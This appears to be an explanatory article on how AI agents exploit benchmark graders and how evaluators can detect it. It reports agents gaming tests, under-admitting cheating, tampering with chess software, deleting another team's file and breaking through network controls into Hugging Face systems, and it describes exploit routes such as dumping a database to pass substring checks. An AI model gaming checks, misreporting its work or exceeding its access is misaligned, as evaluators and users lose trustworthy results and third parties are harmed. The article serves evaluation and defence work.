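WebArena now has a repaired version, WebArena-Verified. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), the benchmark's designers audited the tasks and reference answers and made the graders deterministic, so that the same run always gets the same verdict. Repaired benchmarks still need upkeep. *Web$hell* (2026) had to leave out 23 of the 812 tasks because they needed a copy of Wikipedia that could no longer be downloaded.

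Wang and colleagues tested automatic repair by having a second agent patch each fault that BenchJack exploited. After three rounds, BenchJack found no working exploit for WebArena or OSWorld, and could exploit fewer than 10% of tasks in SWE-bench Pro and AgentBench, a mixed set of agent tasks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly exploitable after one round of patches. The researchers attribute this to basic design choices, such as letting the agent and the grader share an environment. The patches were experimental, so the results don't show that the official benchmarks are now secure.

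Coding benchmarks are hard to secure because the grader usually has to run the agent's code, which can then interfere with the result. In *Who Grades the Agent?*, Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) propose running the code in one environment and comparing its output with the expected answers in another. They converted 180 of 202 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software projects. The new graders agreed with the originals on 98.7% of ordinary attempts. The original graders accepted 230 of 429 test attacks, while the new ones accepted none.

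In a harder test, the researchers let attacking agents read the grading code but not the expected answers. The new graders rejected 75% of the attacks, and most of those that got through exploited weak tests in the original tasks. Secure graders therefore still need better tests, such as the stronger ones that rejected many patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified. Houlamy and colleagues also report that SWE-Lancer still grades on the agent's machine, while Terminal-Bench has begun to adopt a safer method.

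### Five controls

Evaluators can check for shortcuts in five ways:

| Control | Expected result | What a surprise suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Run a null agent, which does nothing | 0% | The starting state already counts as success, or the grader accepts empty work |
| Run an agent that guesses or always gives the same answer | 0%, or the rate expected by chance | The answers are predictable, or the grader ignores wrong answers listed beside the right one |
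| Remove a tool or input that the task should require | About the null agent's score | The agent can succeed without it |
| Make the task impossible | 0% | The agent took a shortcut, or the task is still possible |
| Read transcripts of successful runs | The agent did the intended work | The score includes shortcuts |

The null agent and the fixed-answer agent cost almost nothing to run, so designers can try them on every draft task.

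### When a null agent passes 20 of 50 tasks

Suppose a null agent passes 20 of a benchmark's 50 tasks, for a score of 40%. Three real agents get these results:

| | Passes on those 20 tasks | Passes on the other 30 | Score | Score minus 40 points | Pass rate on the other 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20 | 10 | 60% | 20% | 33% |
| Agent B | 5 | 25 | 60% | 20% | 83% |
| Agent C | 0 | 15 | 30% | −10% | 50% |

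Subtracting 40 points makes Agents A and B look equal, although B solved far more of the tasks that require work. It also gives Agent C a negative score. The subtraction assumes that every agent passes all 20 tasks that a null agent passes, but an agent that acts can fail some of them, for example by granting a forbidden refund.

The standard exam correction for guessing has a similar problem. If an agent solves a share k of the tasks and does no better than the null agent's pass rate g on the rest, its score is

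S = k + (1 − k) · g

and so

k = (S − g) / (1 − g)

With S = 60% and g = 40%, k is 33%. This estimate is right for Agent A but much too low for Agent B, which often takes a wrong action instead of doing nothing.

Evaluators who have results for each task can drop the 20 faulty tasks and recalculate the score from the other 30. The total alone isn't enough, because an agent that passed 30 of the 50 tasks could have passed anywhere from 10 to 30 of the sound ones.

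Repairing the tasks is better than dropping them, because without them the benchmark may no longer test whether agents know when to refuse. Designers could pair each request for a forbidden refund with a nearly identical request that the rules allow, and count the pair as solved only if the agent handles both correctly. A null agent would fail every pair, and so would an agent that grants every refund.

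### Agents that list every answer

Zhu and colleagues also tested an agent that replied with the entire database. It passed 40% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 9.6% of its retail tasks, compared with 38% and 6% for the do-nothing agent. The extra passes came from tasks where the grader only searched the reply for a piece of text. Designers can prevent this by requiring a single final answer in a fixed format.

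If a language model grades the answers, evaluators should also test it on answers they know are wrong. In one WebArena task, the agent has to work out how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes, but the grading model accepted an answer that added up to 53 minutes.

### Removing what the task should require

To test whether the refund task requires reading the ticket, evaluators could remove the agent's access to the database. If the agent still passes, the task doesn't require reading the ticket. Other tests had the same kind of weakness. The simple agent solved half of a WebVoyager sample with only a Google search, and the models answered search questions from memory.

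A fall in the score is harder to interpret, because an agent may give up when a tool is missing even if it could have finished the task another way. The fall then shows that the agent relied on the tool, but not that the task requires it.

Evaluators can also remove a suspected shortcut. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) did this with coding tasks in which agents could read and edit the tests. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but it also lowered scores on ordinary tasks, because tests help honest agents too. A lower score after such a change therefore does not directly measure how much the agent had cheated. Letting agents read but not edit the tests restored most of the honest performance, although agents could still write code that only worked for the tested cases.

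### Making the task impossible

ImpossibleBench checks whether agents cheat by giving them instructions and tests that contradict each other. In one version, Zhong and colleagues changed a single expected value, so that a test might require 3 where the right answer is 2. In the other, they added a test that contradicts an existing one. The instructions told agents to stop and report faulty tests instead of working around them, so any agent that passed had disobeyed the instructions.

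On SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of the versions with a changed value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of short programming problems with a changed value.

These rates depend heavily on the test conditions. With the strictest instructions, GPT-5 cheated on 1% of the short problems with contradictory tests, but the rate reached 92% with looser instructions. Giving agents a way to end the run and ask for human help lowered GPT-5's rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, but Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less.

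A 54% pass rate on impossible tasks doesn't mean that 54% of an agent's ordinary successes are cheats. An agent can't pass an impossible task honestly, and these agents had up to ten submissions with feedback, so they had more reason to cheat than on a task they could solve.

The impossible versions need checking too. Zhong and colleagues ran each SWE-bench version with the original human fix and with no fix at all, and discarded it if either passed. This catches tasks that are still possible, but not broken test files that fail every submission. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) later left out 54 of 348 tasks with a changed value and 66 of 348 with contradictory tests because the changes had broken the test files. Many kinds of cheating would also fail on these tasks, so including them could make cheating look rarer than it is. Designers could catch broken test files by submitting a deliberate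 cheat that ought to pass.

### Reading the successful runs

Transcripts can reveal shortcuts that nobody thought to test for. IQuest-Coder-V1's developers claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but Wang and colleagues report that the model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the projects' version histories. Excluding those answers, its score would be about 61%, although it might have solved some of those tasks without copying.

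Evaluators should read a random sample of successful runs, including some from every task family. Even if they read 50 and find no shortcuts, the true share of successful runs that used one could plausibly be as high as 6%.

Language models can screen far more transcripts than people can read, but they miss many cheats. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, the models caught 86% to 89% of cheats on the short programming problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. If a model catches half of all cheats and flags 10% of successes, with no false alarms, then about 20% of successes involved cheating.

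NIST used a tool to screen transcripts from earlier evaluations, and people confirmed each case of successful cheating. The human check guards against false alarms, but NIST warns that the tool may have missed some cases. Asking agents whether they cheated is not a substitute for reviewing transcripts. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in an AISI study cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most didn't admit it when asked.

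### How often agents take shortcuts

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat in 25 scenarios. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the full range:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
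|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The rates are imprecise because there are few scenarios. For Claude Opus 5.5, the interval is 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between the leading models could be due to chance. The difference between 4% and 50% is far too large for that.

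Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers more than shortcuts past a grader. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. Evaluators therefore can't use the rates to correct scores on other benchmarks. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, solved 80% of SWE-bench Verified. Its result on the tracker doesn't show that it cheated there, but is a good reason to read those transcripts.

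In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) measured how much cheating affected a benchmark score. The study ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 transcripts. With the basic instructions, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of passes involved cheating. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others found the answers in the evaluation software.

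Explicit rules and warnings reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But under the strictest instructions, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before under some of the new instructions. Instructions alone therefore don't reliably prevent shortcuts.

Agents can also learn shortcuts from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments with about 20,000 agents, in which agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy, 33% cheated. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. If evaluators let agents share notes between runs, one agent's shortcut could raise the scores of many others.

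### When an unintended route shows real ability

One objection to these controls is that finding an unintended route can take skill, sometimes more than the task itself. Whether such a route should count as a success depends on the claim the score is meant to support.

Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, describes an experiment by Palisade Research in which models had to beat a very strong chess program. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game's software in 88% of runs and never won fairly. Its wins show that it can find and exploit a weakness in its environment, not that it plays chess well.

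The same distinction matters for tests of dangerous abilities. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation got around network controls and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for material about their tasks. Any passes they gained this way would be weak evidence that they could solve the assigned tasks. But the break-in itself, which took much more skill than looking up a published answer, is strong evidence of offensive ability. An evaluator who recorded only a failed or invalid run would miss that evidence.

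When a test is meant to support a claim about useful work, evaluators can ask whether the agent's method would also be available in the target domain and whether the user would accept the result. An agent that fixes a bug in an unexpected but sound way meets both conditions. One that copies a published fix might satisfy a user of that open-source project, but the method wouldn't work on a company's private code. If the agent changes the tests instead, the user wouldn't accept the result because the bug is still there.

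Agents that take shortcuts often seem to know that users would object. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that models exploited faults in METR's scoring and showed they knew users wouldn't want this. A shortcut is therefore weak evidence that the agent misunderstood the task. It is also weak evidence that the agent couldn't have done it properly, so the 26.1% of tasks that Kouremetis's models solved honestly may understate their ability.

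Before seeing any results, designers should decide which routes to a solution are allowed and state them in the instructions. Evaluators can then report intended successes, unintended successes and failures separately. To find out whether an agent that took a shortcut also has the intended ability, they need to remove the shortcut and run the task again.
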